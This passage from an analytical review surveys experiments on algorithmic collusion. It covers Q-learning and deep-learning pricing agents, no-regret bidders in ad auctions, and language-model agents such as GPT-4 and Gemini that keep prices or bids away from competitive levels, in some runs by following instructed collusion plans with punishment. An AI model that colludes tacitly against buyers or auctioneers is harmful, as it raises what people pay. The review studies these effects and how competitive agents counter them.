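Several later studies kept this market and replaced one of the two Q-learners. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2025) used two programs based on neural networks. Deep Q-networks (DQN) estimate the same values as Q-learning, but use a network instead of a table and learn from random samples of past periods. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) directly adjusts the probability of choosing each price, in small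 steps. When each played against a copy of itself, the collusion index was about 0.1 for DQN and close to zero for PPO, compared with about 0.6 for Q-learning.

Deng and colleagues trained a Q-learner against a copy of itself for a million periods, switched off its learning, and gave a new DQN or PPO seller 100,000 periods to adapt to it. Han paired a Q-learner with a DQN-type program and let both keep learning. Xu, in *Tacit Collusion by Pricing Algorithm with Rule-Based Rivals*, paired a Q-learner with a best-response agent, which does not learn.

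| Q-learner's rival | Q-learner's price | Rival's price | Average price, as a share of the way from Nash to monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another Q-learner (Calvano and colleagues) | 1.78 | 1.78 | 68% |
| DQN (Deng and colleagues) | 1.80 | 1.60 | 50% |
| PPO (Deng and colleagues) | 1.75 | 1.60 | 45% |
| DQN-type program (Han) | 1.68 | 1.59 | 36% |
| Best-response agent (Xu) | 1.70 | 1.59 | 38% |

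The prices are approximate. Han's come from a single run, in which the Q-learner cycled through four prices that average 1.68, and some of Han's other runs never settled. Still, the results are similar, with one competitive program leaving the average price between a third and a half of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price.

The competitive programs stop near 1.60 because going lower would reduce their profit. If the Q-learner stays at 1.80, the most profitable reply is 1.61. At that price the undercutter earns 0.364, more than under joint monopoly, and the Q-learner earns roughly the Nash profit. Deng and colleagues found a very similar split, in which the DQN and PPO sellers mostly had an index above 1 and the Q-learner's was around zero. The pair's average was therefore still at least about 0.5, not much below the 0.6 of two Q-learners, so the DQN or PPO seller mainly took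 profit from the Q-learner.

A Q-learner that could still learn might have responded to losing its profit, and Xu's experiment shows how. Because a best-response agent partly matches its rival's price increases, a high price costs the Q-learner less profit than it would against a rival that stayed at the Nash price, as in the earlier example with linear demand. In all 1,000 of Xu's runs, the Q-learner settled at a price of 1.70, where its index was 0.18, slightly better than Nash. The best-response agent gained much more from the Q-learner's high price, with an index of 0.85.

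Xu also proves a more general result for two sellers who each follow a fixed rule that responds to the other's last price. If one of them switches to a learning program, neither seller's price falls, provided that the learner is patient enough and fully learns its rival's rule, and that under this rule the rival never lowers its price when the learner raises its own and never charges more than the learner. A learner that cut its price below the old level would earn less than before, because its rival would match or undercut the new price. Prices may stay the same, as they do if the rival was already charging the monopoly price.

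Rules that look aggressive can produce the highest prices. One of Xu's rules undercuts the rival's last price by one step, unless that price is already at the Nash level. Against this rule, the Q-learner went to the monopoly price of 1.925 and the undercutter to about 1.89. The learner effectively chose both prices, because its rival would stay one step below whatever it charged.

These experiments began with two rule-following sellers, so they show how a patient learner raises a competitive price. Xu also tested the opposite change, in which the second seller went back to best-responding after both had switched to Q-learning and the first one's index had reached about 0.9. Prices fell, but only to the same 1.70 and 1.59 as before.

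The Q-learner's discount factor matters more here than anything the best-response agent does. When it was 0.5 instead of 0.95, the Q-learner charged 1.55 and the best-response agent 1.51, only about an eighth of the way from Nash to monopoly. With a lower discount factor, the Q-learner gives less weight to the profit it would earn later, after its rival follows a price increase.

Some of Deng and colleagues' results conflict with their conclusion that a mixture of algorithms encourages competition. They also paired PPO with DQN, training each in its own copy of the market and exchanging the updated programs every 1,000 periods. In PPO's copy, PPO stayed near the Nash price while DQN rose toward the monopoly price. Two PPO sellers would both have stayed near Nash. With identical goods, where the Nash price was 0 and the monopoly price 0.5, PPO settled at around 0.4 against DQN. So although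 replacing a Q-learner with a more competitive program lowers prices, pairing two different competitive programs seems, if anything, to raise them compared with pairing two copies of the same one.

### When every seller avoids bad prices

Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, show mathematically that prices do fall to the Nash level under certain conditions. They start from the modest requirement that a program should learn to stop choosing prices that have almost always been worse than some other price.

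One price is d-dominated by another if, against the rivals' past actions, it would have earned at least as much as the other in at most a fraction d of periods. A program is domination-avoiding if, for any tolerance ε > 0, there is some d > 0 such that the program eventually chooses d-dominated prices in at most a fraction ε of periods. This must hold whatever the rivals do.

According to the theorem, if every player in a finite game uses a domination-avoiding program, the share of periods in which they choose actions removable by iterated elimination goes to zero. Iterated elimination first removes every action that earns less than some other single action whatever the rivals do. It then removes any action that is now worse than an alternative whichever of their remaining actions the rivals choose, and repeats this step until no more actions can be removed.

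In Calvano and colleagues' market, the elimination goes quickly. Even if the rival charges the highest available price, about 1.99, the best reply is 1.68, so pricing above 1.68 always earns less than pricing at 1.68. Once both sellers abandon those higher prices, the highest best reply falls to 1.56, then to 1.51 and 1.49 in the next rounds. The same process removes low prices. Nisan and Zerah prove that, for two sellers with equal costs and this form of demand, only prices within two steps of the Nash price survive, which here means within about 0.08 of 1.47.

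Many learning programs are domination-avoiding, including fictitious play, in which a seller best-responds to the whole record of its rivals' prices, and multiplicative weights, which steadily shifts probability toward prices that have done well. These programs can also take past prices into account, because if a seller runs a separate domination-avoiding program for each of the 225 states, the combination is still domination-avoiding.

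Q-learning is outside the class because its estimates include future profits. In the worked example, charging 1.925 earned less than undercutting in that period, but the program still rated it higher because of the profits expected to follow. A domination-avoiding program can't accept lower profit now for higher profit later. Nisan and Zerah regard this as the main limitation of their result, since a sufficiently sophisticated seller would want to do so.

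The theorem's assumption that every seller satisfies the condition is crucial to the question of how many competitive sellers are enough. The first round of elimination works even if the rival does not satisfy the condition, so a single domination-avoiding seller will rarely charge more than about 1.68. Later rounds require the rival to satisfy it too, so the theorem does not guarantee a lower price. If the rival always charges 1.80, the domination-avoiding seller will learn to charge about 1.61, much as the DQN and PPO sellers did. The theorem also gives no speed of convergence, so prices could stay above the Nash price for a long time even if every seller satisfies the condition.

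### Sellers without regret

Regulators might find it easier to require that a pricing program have no regret, meaning its average profit ends up no worse than that of the best single fixed price in hindsight. Nisan and Zerah tested two common no-regret programs in Calvano and colleagues' market, and both pairs converged to the Nash price. They then proved that having no regret does not by itself guarantee this outcome.

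Their counterexample uses a simpler market in which buyers must buy from one of the two sellers, cost is zero and the Nash price is 2. Suppose both sellers charge 10 in 100 of every 101 periods and 1,000 in the remaining one, which is the same period for both. Each earns an average of about 9.90 per period. If one seller had instead always charged about 8, the best fixed price near 10, it would have earned only 7.06, because it would have missed the high profits from charging 1,000. Always charging slightly less than 1,000 would have earned it 9.82. No fixed price does better than 9.90, so neither seller has any regret.

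No real buyer would pay 1,000 for a product that normally costs 10, and Nisan and Zerah prove the result only for this kind of market. The example still shows a flaw in the requirement, which compares the program only with fixed prices and so overlooks the obvious improvement of charging 8 whenever it would have charged 10 and leaving its other prices unchanged. Programs with no internal regret meet a stricter requirement that also covers such substitutions. They are all domination-avoiding, so two of them cannot keep prices high in the logit market.

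*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* studies a market where only one of two sellers uses a no-regret pricing program. That seller commits to its program first, and the other chooses its prices knowing what the program is. The paper proves that prices end up far above the competitive level for any no-regret program, even if the second seller never reacts to what the first one does.

A market for identical goods shows how this can happen. Suppose buyers will pay up to 10 and cost is zero. Each period, the second seller draws a random price between 3.68 and 10, with a 3.68/p chance that it is higher than p. The first seller earns 3.68 per period on average at any price in that range, since it makes the sale 92% of the time at a price of 4, for example, and 46% of the time at 8. If the second seller makes its highest price slightly more likely, the first seller's best price is just under 10,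 and a no-regret program will learn to charge it.

The first seller then makes the sale in the 37% of periods when its rival draws 10, and the second makes it in the other 63%. Each earns about 3.68, and buyers pay 7.36 on average, although the Nash price is zero. Neither seller has threatened or punished the other, and the no-regret seller has chosen its best price against its rival's behavior.

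Multiplicative weights would also learn to charge just under 10 here, although two sellers using it would compete in the logit market. One competitive seller is therefore not enough when the other can anticipate how it learns. In the Q-learning experiments, by contrast, neither seller was designed to exploit the other.

### Comparing profits and forgetting prices

Han found that giving pricing programs a concern for relative profit raised prices. In theory, caring about beating their rivals gave the producers and entrants in earlier sections good reason to compete harder. The difference comes from how Han built the concern into the programs.

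Han's sellers still maximise their own profit, but they remember only the periods in which they did not earn more than their rival. With equal costs, those are the periods in which they charged at least as much as the rival, so they learn almost nothing from successful undercuts. The most profitable of the remembered periods tend to be those in which both prices were high.

Two such DQN sellers settled on a price of 1.79 after about 375,000 periods, less than half the time that ordinary Q-learners need. Without the filter, the same programs mostly charged 1.47 or 1.51. The filtered sellers each charged the same price whatever the other had done, and did not learn to punish. When Han forced one to undercut, both were back at the old price in the next period. This is not collusion by Harrington's definition, because nothing deters a price cut.

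A rival that learned from all its experience could take advantage of this, and Han's test of one filtered seller against one unfiltered seller suggests that it does. The filtered seller mostly charged 1.55 and its rival 1.51. The average price was about an eighth of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price, compared with about 70% of the way when both sellers used the filter. This is one of the clearest cases of a single competitive program removing most of the price increase. However, the filtered seller was still learning and had not already settled on a high price with a copy of itself, so the experiment shows that one competitive seller can keep high prices from developing, but not that it can bring them down once they are established.

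When a filtered DQN-type seller instead faced a Q-learner with the same kind of filter, both charged 1.83, a higher price than two filtered DQN-type sellers charged when facing each other. Mixing the two types of program did not prevent high prices when both learned from the same one-sided selection of experience.

Sellers can also differ in how much of the past they respond to. Siegieda and Zawisza (2026) tested this with Q-learners that take turns changing their prices for identical goods. In the baseline, both sellers respond to the rival's last price. In the other two versions, one seller still does this, while its rival responds either to no past prices or to both sellers' last prices. Siegieda later examined 1,000 runs of each combination in more detail in *Convergence to multiple price equilibria in algorithmic collusion*.

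With equal memory, some pairs settled on a fixed price, while others cycled, undercutting each other step by step until one jumped back to a high price. Only a minority of runs ended at the monopoly price. With unequal memory, cycles were rarer or absent, and more pairs settled on a fixed price above the competitive level. The later analysis supports Siegieda and Zawisza's conclusion, drawn from the average results, that unequal memory stabilises collusion.

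This makes sense for the seller with no memory. It cannot respond to its rival's last price, so it charges a single price once it stops experimenting, and a cycle needs two sellers that react to each other. A stable price is not necessarily higher, though, because a cycle can have the same average. The seller with less memory is also not designed to be more competitive, since both sellers are Q-learners that value future profit. The study therefore mainly shows that differences between sellers need not lead to competition.

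Limiting what sellers can see has a different effect when it applies to both of them. Deng and colleagues had two Q-learners set prices simultaneously. Prices came close to the Nash level when each learner saw only its own last price, but stayed well above it when each also saw its rival's.

### People and programs in the same market

Werner used a market simple enough for people to play in a laboratory. Sixty simulated buyers each want one unit and will pay up to 4. Two or three sellers with no costs choose whole-number prices from 0 to 5, and the seller with the lowest price gets all the customers. The benchmark Nash price is 1 and the monopoly price is 4. After each round, the game continues with a probability of 95%, which acts as a discount factor of 0.95.

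Under a trigger strategy, colluding at the monopoly price pays here when the discount factor is at least 0.4 with two sellers and 0.625 with three, both well below 0.95.

Werner ran ten million simulations for each market size with different settings for learning and experimentation, then chose the program that was most profitable across all possible situations, with a penalty if a rival could exploit it. This favoured programs that returned to a high price after a disruption. The best ones followed a strategy known as "win-stay, lose-shift", which repeats a choice that worked and changes one that did not. In the mixed markets, the chosen program no longer learned. The human sellers knew which of their rivals were programs, but not how those programs had learned or what strategy they used.

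With two sellers, two programs charged more than two people did, but replacing one program with a person brought prices down to about what two people charged. This fits the German petrol data, in which margins in two-station markets rose only when both stations had adopted pricing software. But two people can also price above the Nash level, so one person did not necessarily make the market fully competitive.

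Markets with two people and one program were more competitive than markets with three people, the opposite of what the two-seller results might suggest. When a second program replaced another person, prices could rise again and even exceed those in all-human markets, especially when the people were inexperienced. One human seller therefore did not reliably keep prices down against two programs, whereas in German markets with three stations, one station without the software was enough to keep margins from rising.

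The three-seller results rest on few independent observations. People met different opponents in successive games, so Werner had only seven independent groups for the all-human markets and seven for those with two people and one program. A program's effect also seems to depend on its strategy. In an earlier experiment by Normann and Sternberg, which Werner describes, markets with two people and one tit-for-tat program were more collusive than markets with three people. Whether the people knew they were facing a program made no difference.

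## Learning algorithms and language models as bidders in auctions

The Q-learning sellers kept their prices high against a more competitive program because they still made some sales. In an auction for a single item, a bidder that holds back gets nothing if a rival bids slightly more, so it has a much stronger reason to respond than those sellers did. In simulated auctions between two learning programs, one competitive bidder is usually enough to raise both bids to the Nash level. Experiments with language models have mostly varied the instructions or the number of bidders, so they provide less evidence about the effect of a competitive minority.

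### Why two Q-learners bid low

Much of this research concerns display advertising. When someone opens a web page, an exchange auctions the advertising space within milliseconds, and software bids on behalf of advertisers, who may take part in thousands of auctions a day. Most exchanges used to run second-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Since 2019, several, including Google's, have switched to first-price auctions.

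Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, simulated first-price and second-price auctions with two Q-learners that each valued the item at 1. They could bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and a coin toss settled ties. Both bidding 0.95 is a Nash equilibrium in either format. These programs were simpler than the ones that set prices, because they kept no record of past bids and each stored only 19 estimates, one for each possible bid. After a million auctions, the second-price pairs were all bidding 0.95. The first-price pairs had settled on much lower bids, and the auctioneer's revenue averaged only 0.24.

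Suppose bidders A and B both bid 0.30 in the first-price auction. Each wins half the time and earns 0.35 per auction on average. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.99, that is worth 35 in total. Eventually A tries 0.35, wins every time and earns 0.65, so it switches to that bid. B now wins nothing, so its estimate of what bidding 0.30 is worth slowly falls, and it starts trying other bids.

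If B also settles on 0.35, each again wins half the time but pays more, so bidding 0.35 is now worth only 32.5. A's estimate for 0.30 is still 35, because the program updates only the estimate for the bid it has just made. A therefore goes back to 0.30, and if B does too at about the same time, both are bidding 0.30 again.

A first-price winner also saves money by lowering its bid to just above its rival's. In a second-price auction the winner already pays the rival's bid, so lowering its own saves nothing, and bids therefore only move up. Banchio and Skrzypacz tested other explanations, for example by letting the programs try only neighbouring bids or starting them at 0.40 in both formats, and the difference between the formats remained. When they artificially pushed the programs to try lower bids, second-price bids also tended to settle below the Nash level.

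The programs cannot punish each other in this cycle, because they do not remember what the other did. Banchio and Skrzypacz call the outcome tacitly collusive, but it does not meet Harrington's definition, which requires a reward-punishment scheme. The programs would also do far better if they both bid 0.05. While both are experimenting, a bid of 0.05 almost never wins, so they rarely learn how profitable it would be if both made it.

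### What the auctioneer can change

When Google switched auction formats, it began telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won. With this information, a program can work out after each auction what every possible bid would have earned and update all 19 estimates at once. In the example, A would calculate that 0.30 now earns nothing against a rival at 0.35, so it would have no reason to go back to 0.30. When Banchio and Skrzypacz gave their Q-learners this feedback, bids rose to around 0.90. But they warn that more sophisticated programs could use the same information to track each other's bids and collude more effectively.

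They also added a third Q-learner. This made low bids harder to sustain at a discount factor of 0.99, but low bids returned when they raised the factor to 0.999.

Another version added an outsider whose bid was equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, regardless of what the two Q-learners did. The Q-learners then mostly bid 0.60 or 0.65, a little over half of the way from 0.24 to the Nash bid. Even two bidders who colluded perfectly would bid 0.50 against such an outsider, since a bid of 0.05 would lose to it 95% of the time. Therefore, only the last 0.10 to 0.15 of the increase suggests that the Q-learners were competing harder with each other.

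### Q-learners with different settings

In *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, Martin Bichler, Alok Gupta and Matthias Oberlechner repeated the first-price experiment with 100 runs of 500,000 auctions for each pair of programs. Two copies of the original Q-learner again settled on low bids, but small changes to both copies prevented this.

The original programs started with an estimate of 100 for every bid, more than any bid could be worth, so they tried every bid early on. When both programs instead started with estimates of zero and kept experimenting at a constant rate, they reached the Nash equilibrium. With the original starting estimates but a discount factor of 0.25 instead of 0.99, they came close to it. When the only change was that experimentation never declined, bids moved in cycles and often returned to low levels.

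Bichler and colleagues then paired Q-learners whose settings differed and found that revenue was higher than with two copies of the original. They conclude that the low bids depend on both bidders using the same specific program. But some of the altered programs bid competitively even against their own copies, so a mixed pair may contain one competitive bidder and one that would otherwise bid low. The experiment therefore cannot fully separate the effect of using different programs from the effect of including a more competitive one.

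In the hundreds of thousands of simulated auctions reported in *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023), the number of bidders and the tightness of their budgets affected revenue far more than learning rates, memory decay or the amount of experimentation did. This is compatible with Bichler and colleagues' results, since the settings that made the most difference to their identical pairs were the starting estimates and the discount factor.

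### One bidder that does not stay low

Bichler and colleagues' clearest test of a competitive bidder pairs a Q-learner with Exp3, a no-regret program that gives each bid a weight and chooses bids at random in proportion to their weights. In 1% of auctions it ignores the weights and picks any bid. After each auction, it multiplies the weight of the bid it has just made by

e^(0.01 × profit / probability of choosing that bid)

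Dividing the profit by the bid's probability compensates for how rarely the program tries some bids. At the start, each of the 19 bids has a 1 in 19 chance. If a bid of 0.35 wins and earns 0.65, its weight goes up by 13%. If the program later has a 1 in 1,000 chance of bidding 0.40, but tries it and earns 0.60, that bid's weight increases about 400-fold, and the chance of bidding 0.40 again rises to about one in six. A losing bid earns nothing, so its weight stays the same. Exp3 does not take future profits into account.

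Suppose an Exp3 bidder and one of the original Q-learners have both reached 0.30. The following steps use the settings from the experiment.

1. The Exp3 bidder happens to try 0.35. It wins and earns 0.65, compared with an average of 0.35 at the old bid, and soon bids 0.35 most of the time.
2. The Q-learner stays at 0.30 and loses. Each loss lowers its estimate for that bid by only 0.05%, so the estimate takes about 150 losses to fall from 35 to 32.5. At some point another bid has a higher estimate, and the Q-learner switches.
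3. Suppose the Q-learner now bids 0.35 as well. Each bidder earns 0.325 on average. If the Exp3 bidder tries 0.30, it loses and gains nothing, but if it tries 0.40, it wins and earns 0.60. It therefore moves up.
4. The Q-learner may go back to 0.30, as it would with a copy of itself, but the Exp3 bidder does not follow it down. The Q-learner loses again, and its estimate for 0.30 falls further.
5. The same process continues up to 0.90. There, each earns 0.05 on average by winning half the time, and a bidder that moved to 0.95 would win every time but also earn 0.05. Neither gains by bidding more.

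In the experiment, two Exp3 bidders quickly reached the Nash bids of 0.90 to 0.95. A Q-learner paired with an Exp3 bidder also reached them, but more slowly. Bichler and colleagues say that convergence can take thousands of auctions, which is a long time for a shop that changes prices once a day but not for an advertiser that bids thousands of times a day.

They also found no collusion when Q-learners bid against a program that used Thompson sampling. Such a program keeps a probability distribution for the average profit of each bid. Before each auction, it draws one number from each distribution and makes the bid with the highest draw. A bid it has rarely tried has a wide distribution, so that bid sometimes gets the highest draw and is tried again. As results accumulate, the distributions narrow and the program settles on the bids that have earned the most.

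Some mixed pairs did not reach the Nash level, so the paper's conclusion that mixed pairs converge "throughout" is slightly too strong. UCB1 and ε-greedy could both end up below the Nash bids when paired with some of the Q-learners. UCB1 adds a bonus to the average profit of bids it has rarely tried, while ε-greedy usually makes the bid with the highest average profit so far and otherwise picks one at random. Two UCB1 bidders paired with each other also settled on low bids, much as the original Q-learners did, although a UCB1 bidder bid significantly more against Exp3.

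One competitive program had a larger effect in these auctions than in the pricing experiments, where it closed between half and two-thirds of the gap to the Nash price. Sellers who were undercut in those experiments still earned roughly the Nash profit, whereas a bidder who is outbid earns nothing. The competitive bidder's own bid raises revenue by only one step, as the lone competitor's does in the textbook auction. The rest of the increase comes from the losing bidder's response.

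That suggests one Exp3 bidder could also have a large effect on a bigger group, because it would take the item from all the others at once. However, Bichler and colleagues tested mixtures only in pairs, where one competitive bidder is half the market. Both programs also learned from the first auction onward, so the results show that a competitive bidder can prevent low bids. They don't show that it can end low bids once two Q-learners have settled on them.

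Theory covers only the case in which all bidders learn in a similar way. Xiaotie Deng and three colleagues proved in 2022 that "mean-based" programs such as Exp3, which rarely choose a bid whose average profit has been clearly lower than another's, converge to the Nash equilibrium in this kind of auction if at least two bidders share the highest value. As with the domination-avoiding sellers, the proof does not cover the case in which only one bidder uses such a program.

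### Low bids at the Nash equilibrium

Some advertising exchanges reported losing revenue after they switched to first-price auctions. Bichler and colleagues offer a possible explanation other than collusion. Advertisers usually give an agency a fixed budget and judge it by its return on investment (profit divided by the amount spent). An agency with this goal prefers a few cheap wins to many expensive ones.

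Suppose two bidders' values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the minimum bid is 0.05. At the Nash equilibrium, a bidder that maximises profit bids about 0.50 for an item it values at 1. If both bidders maximise their return on investment instead, the formula in the paper gives a Nash bid of

1/(1 − ln 0.05)

or about 0.25. An outside observer who assumed that the bidders wanted profit would conclude that they were holding back, even though neither could do better by bidding more.

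In a second-price auction, both types of bidder bid their value, so revenue is higher than in a first-price auction if they care about return on investment. Even if only one of the two does, revenue in the first-price auction is about 30% lower. In further simulations, three Exp3 bidders learned these equilibrium bids over ten million auctions. A competitive bidder with the same goal cannot correct such low bids, because the Nash equilibrium is already low. A profit-maximising bidder would bid more, but that would change the equilibrium rather than restore it.

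Which auction format earns more also depends on the bidding software. According to *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid*, first-price auctions earn less than second-price auctions when bidders use contextual bandits, which learn by trial and error and take the features of each auction into account. First-price auctions earn more when the software adjusts its bids to spread a fixed budget over many auctions.

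### Language models that lower their bids

Fish and colleagues ran the same kind of first-price auction with two bidders, both using OpenAI's GPT-4. They told each bidder its value for the item, which was the same for both, and showed it the results of up to 100 previous auctions, including the lowest bid that would have won. They instructed the bidders to seek the highest long-run profit and encouraged them to experiment. In one version of the instructions, they also said that lower bids mean lower payments, and in the other that higher bids win more often.

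Over 24 runs of 300 auctions each, bidders that read about lower payments often bid well below their value and earned an average of 11.5% of it per auction. Those that read about winning more auctions bid nearly their full value and earned 0.6%. Two bidders who both bid almost zero would earn 50% each, so the first group had a collusion index of about 0.23. Two bidders tied at 77% of their value would also earn 11.5% each.

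These bidders held back even though they were told the lowest winning bid, the same feedback that made the Q-learners compete. That feedback therefore doesn't guarantee competition. Fish and colleagues always gave both bidders the same instructions. Pairing a bidder that had read about lower payments with one that had read about winning more often would have been a simple test of a competitive minority. The runs date from March 2024, and newer models may bid differently.

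*Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion*, a 2025 study of repeated Dutch auctions, varied the number of bidders. A platform posts a payout for a task and each bidder decides when to accept, so bidders collude by holding out for more money. In small auctions, several language models obtained payouts above the competitive level without communicating, but payouts returned to that level as the number of bidders grew. Some models coordinated on an obvious moment to accept, while others simply waited.

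The pattern fits the incentives in the study's model and the earlier threshold of 1 − 1/n, which rises with the number of participants. But the extra bidders were not selected for being more competitive than the rest, and adding a participant of any type can make collusion harder, as in the experiments with people. So the result does not show whether replacing one patient bidder with a competitive one would have the same effect.

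Google's Gemini models have also lowered their bids together, but only after being told how. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, used a market in which bidders divide a resource in proportion to their bids and everyone pays what they bid. If the whole resource is worth 2 to each of two bidders, each bids 0.50 at the Nash equilibrium and earns 0.50. If each bids 0.10 instead, each still gets half the resource but earns 0.90.

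When Yao and colleagues told the models to maximise their profit in the current round only, bids went to the Nash level. In the cooperative version, they told the models that everyone would gain if all bids fell by the same factor, and advised them to signal with a low bid, match a rival's low bids and punish a rival that took advantage. In one run, the first bidder cut its bid to 0.10 and the second to 0.20. The first earned 0.57, half as much as the second but still more than at the Nash equilibrium. In its written reasoning, it recommended staying at 0.10 to encourage the second to lower its bid. The pairs eventually came close to the highest combined profit.

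This shows that language models can carry out a plan for collusion, but not that they would find one without help. The experiment also didn't include a bidder that always competes. If one bidder had competed while the other stayed at 0.10, the competitive bidder's most profitable bid would have been about 0.35. It would have earned 1.21, while the cooperator would have earned 0.35, less than the Nash profit. Total bids would have risen from 0.20 to 0.45, about 30% of the way to the Nash total of 1. The cooperator would then have had good reason to bid higher.

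Yao and colleagues tested a competitive move in a separate Cournot game, in which each of two producers makes 5 units at the Nash equilibrium and 3.75 when they cooperate. Once the two were cooperating, the experimenters made one producer choose its best response of 5.625 for a single round. The other responded with 5, then returned to 3.75 after the first cut its output to 2.5. Cooperation therefore survived a brief departure followed by a large concession, but a rival that competed in every round would not have made that concession.

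With more than two participants, the models cooperated when they could see each other's individual choices, but behaved erratically when they saw only the total. The total was enough for each model to calculate its own profit, so Yao and colleagues suggest that the models were also comparing themselves with particular rivals. If so, an auctioneer could make this kind of cooperation harder by not publishing individual bids.

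Language models can also bid too much. *How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium* studied auctions in which the item is worth the same to everyone, but each bidder has only an estimate of that value. The winner is likely to be a bidder who overestimated the value, a problem known as the winner's curse. ChatGPT and DeepSeek lowered their bids to allow for this, but not by enough when the value was high, so they tended to overpay. Learning from past results reduced the problem.

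The Nash bid may no longer be the best response to such aggressive models. Language models could therefore compete too hard by mistake. The experiment did not place one of them among bidders that were keeping their bids low, so it does not show whether such mistakes would break up collusion.

### A best-responding power station

Electricity generators ask for high prices, whereas advertisers offer low ones. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou simulated a market with four generators to test what happens when one of them starts to compete. In each period, every generator offers electricity at prices that start at its true cost and rise with output, and the learning program chooses how steeply they rise. The market operator buys the cheapest combination that the power lines can carry. The generators see the resulting prices across the network but not each other's offers.

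The experiment covered 18 versions of the market, which differed in demand, generators' costs and whether power lines could become full. The generators learned over 100,000 periods. Prices rose above what they would have been if all generators had offered electricity at cost, and rose most where full lines limited competition. The Nash price in such a market may also be above cost, so Seredyński and Tsaousoglou chose three suspicious cases and applied three tests for collusion.

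- **Punishment.** They forced one generator to best-respond to the others' latest offers. The outcome looks collusive if the others temporarily lower their prices, reduce the competitor's profit and then return to their earlier behaviour.
- **Short-sightedness.** They trained the generators again with a very low discount factor and little memory. If the generators had been colluding, this should make it harder for them to learn to keep prices high.
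- **Profitable deviations.** They made all the generators best-respond in turn. The outcome looks collusive if the first ones to do so gain at first but end up earning less than before.

Two of the cases, both with low demand, passed the punishment test. In one, all three rivals lowered their prices in reaction to the best-responding generator. In the other, only two did, but that was enough to reduce the generator's profit. In both cases, the rivals then moved back toward their earlier offers. In the third case, which had higher demand, the rivals hardly reacted and the best-responding generator kept its gains.

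Of these experiments, this one most closely tests whether one competitor can bring down an established high price, because the other three generators had already learned to charge more. The competitor made most of them compete for a while, but the experiment provides no evidence that it moved them permanently to the Nash level. The temporary price cuts also do not prove that the generators were deterring competition, because Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that Q-learning sellers cut their prices even after a partner had raised its own. The electricity study did not check whether its generators did the same.

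The two low-demand cases also passed the test of profitable deviations. The results on short-sightedness are harder to interpret. Short-sighted generators did not consistently lower their offers, although the test had predicted that they would, but their rivals no longer punished a generator that competed. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou count this as evidence of collusion, but it is weak evidence, because generators with hardly any memory cannot respond much to what a rival has done, whatever kept prices high.

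The persistence of high offers also suggests that full power lines explain part of the high prices even in the two cases that the study classifies as consistent with collusion. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou attribute the high price in the third case, which failed all three tests, to the network alone. When the lines cannot bring in enough electricity from elsewhere, a local generator can charge a high price, and a competitive rival on the other side of those lines can do little to lower it.

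## Best-response firms among language-model producers

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou made one power station compete after the others had already learned to charge more. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) put best-response agents into a market of language models for all 300 periods. When the two largest of five producers best-responded, the price came close to the Nash level. This is the most direct support so far for the claim that a few competitive firms can move a market toward equilibrium, although these best-response agents knew more about demand than a real producer would.

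### A market with two decisions

Each firm decides how much to produce and how much to invest in lowering its unit cost. All firms sell at the same price, which halves whenever total output doubles. In the two-firm version,

price = 300 / total output

At the Nash equilibrium, each firm makes 150 units, the price is 1 and the unit cost is 0.50. Each firm earns 75 from sales and invests 15, the maximum allowed, which leaves it with 60. Investing lowers a firm's costs for only one period, so firms must keep investing to keep their costs down.

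This demand curve makes restraint unusually attractive. Customers spend 300 in total whatever the price, so if the firms produce less, they lose no combined revenue and save on costs. Their combined profit keeps rising as output falls toward zero, so the market has no joint-monopoly price. If each firm halves its output to 75 units, the price doubles and each earns 97.50. A firm that then best-responded would produce 137 units and earn 110, only 13% more. Under a trigger strategy, a discount factor of 0.26 is enough to deter this deviation, compared with 0.53 in the earlier example with two producers.

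Deshpande and Jacobson used three kinds of agent. A Nash agent repeats its Nash output and investment every period. A best-response agent uses the market's true formulas to calculate its choice. A language-model agent is not given the formulas or told what kind of rivals it faces. It receives its own past decisions, costs and profits, along with the price and total output in every earlier period. It is prompted to explore widely and maximise profit, and it writes short notes that it can read in later periods.

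### One model against one rival

Against a Nash agent, OpenAI's GPT-4 settled on the Nash output and investment in all three runs, after 30 periods on average. The newer GPT-4o reached them in two of three runs and GPT-4 Turbo in one. Against a best-response agent, GPT-4 again reached the Nash level in all three runs, with average prices of 1.00, 1.00 and 1.01. GPT-4o produced too much in one run, and the price averaged 0.85.

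GPT-4 had some help, because the prompt included each firm's output from "last time", at a price of 1 and with the maximum investment. Those were the Nash choices, so a model that tried other outputs and then returned to its starting point would count as having found the equilibrium.

Under these formulas, the model also earns less if it holds back output against a best-response agent. If the model makes 100 units, its rival makes 145 and the model earns 57.50, less than the 60 it earns by making 150. Even a perfectly patient model would therefore choose the Nash output. Xu's patient Q-learner, by contrast, gained from charging a high price because its best-responding rival raised its price too.

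In nine runs of GPT-4 playing against itself, the average price over the last 50 periods was between 10% and more than 80% above the Nash price, and at times the price more than doubled. The figure in the abstract is "200% above" the Nash level, which would be triple, but prices in the results reach about 200% of that level. Both firms usually earned more than the Nash profit, though not equally.

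### Five firms of different sizes

In the larger market, the five firms have 35%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5% of sales at the Nash equilibrium. Unit costs rise from 0.65 for the largest firm to 0.95 for the smallest. In three runs with GPT-4 controlling all five firms, the average price was 12% to 32% above the Nash price. The four largest firms produced less than their Nash outputs, but the smallest produced more.

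The smallest firm produced extra output without breaking the collusion, and its profit more than doubled. The high price alone could explain the increase, because the firm makes 0.17 on each unit at a price of 1.12 but only 0.05 at the Nash price of 1.

Deshpande and Jacobson then replaced the model running the largest firm with a best-response agent. The price fell but stayed above the Nash level. When they replaced the two largest firms, which together have 60% of the market, the price came close to the Nash level. They repeated the experiment with six firms and found a similar pattern. The average price was up to 15% above the Nash level with models only, within 5% of it when the largest firm best-responded, and about equal to it when the two largest did.

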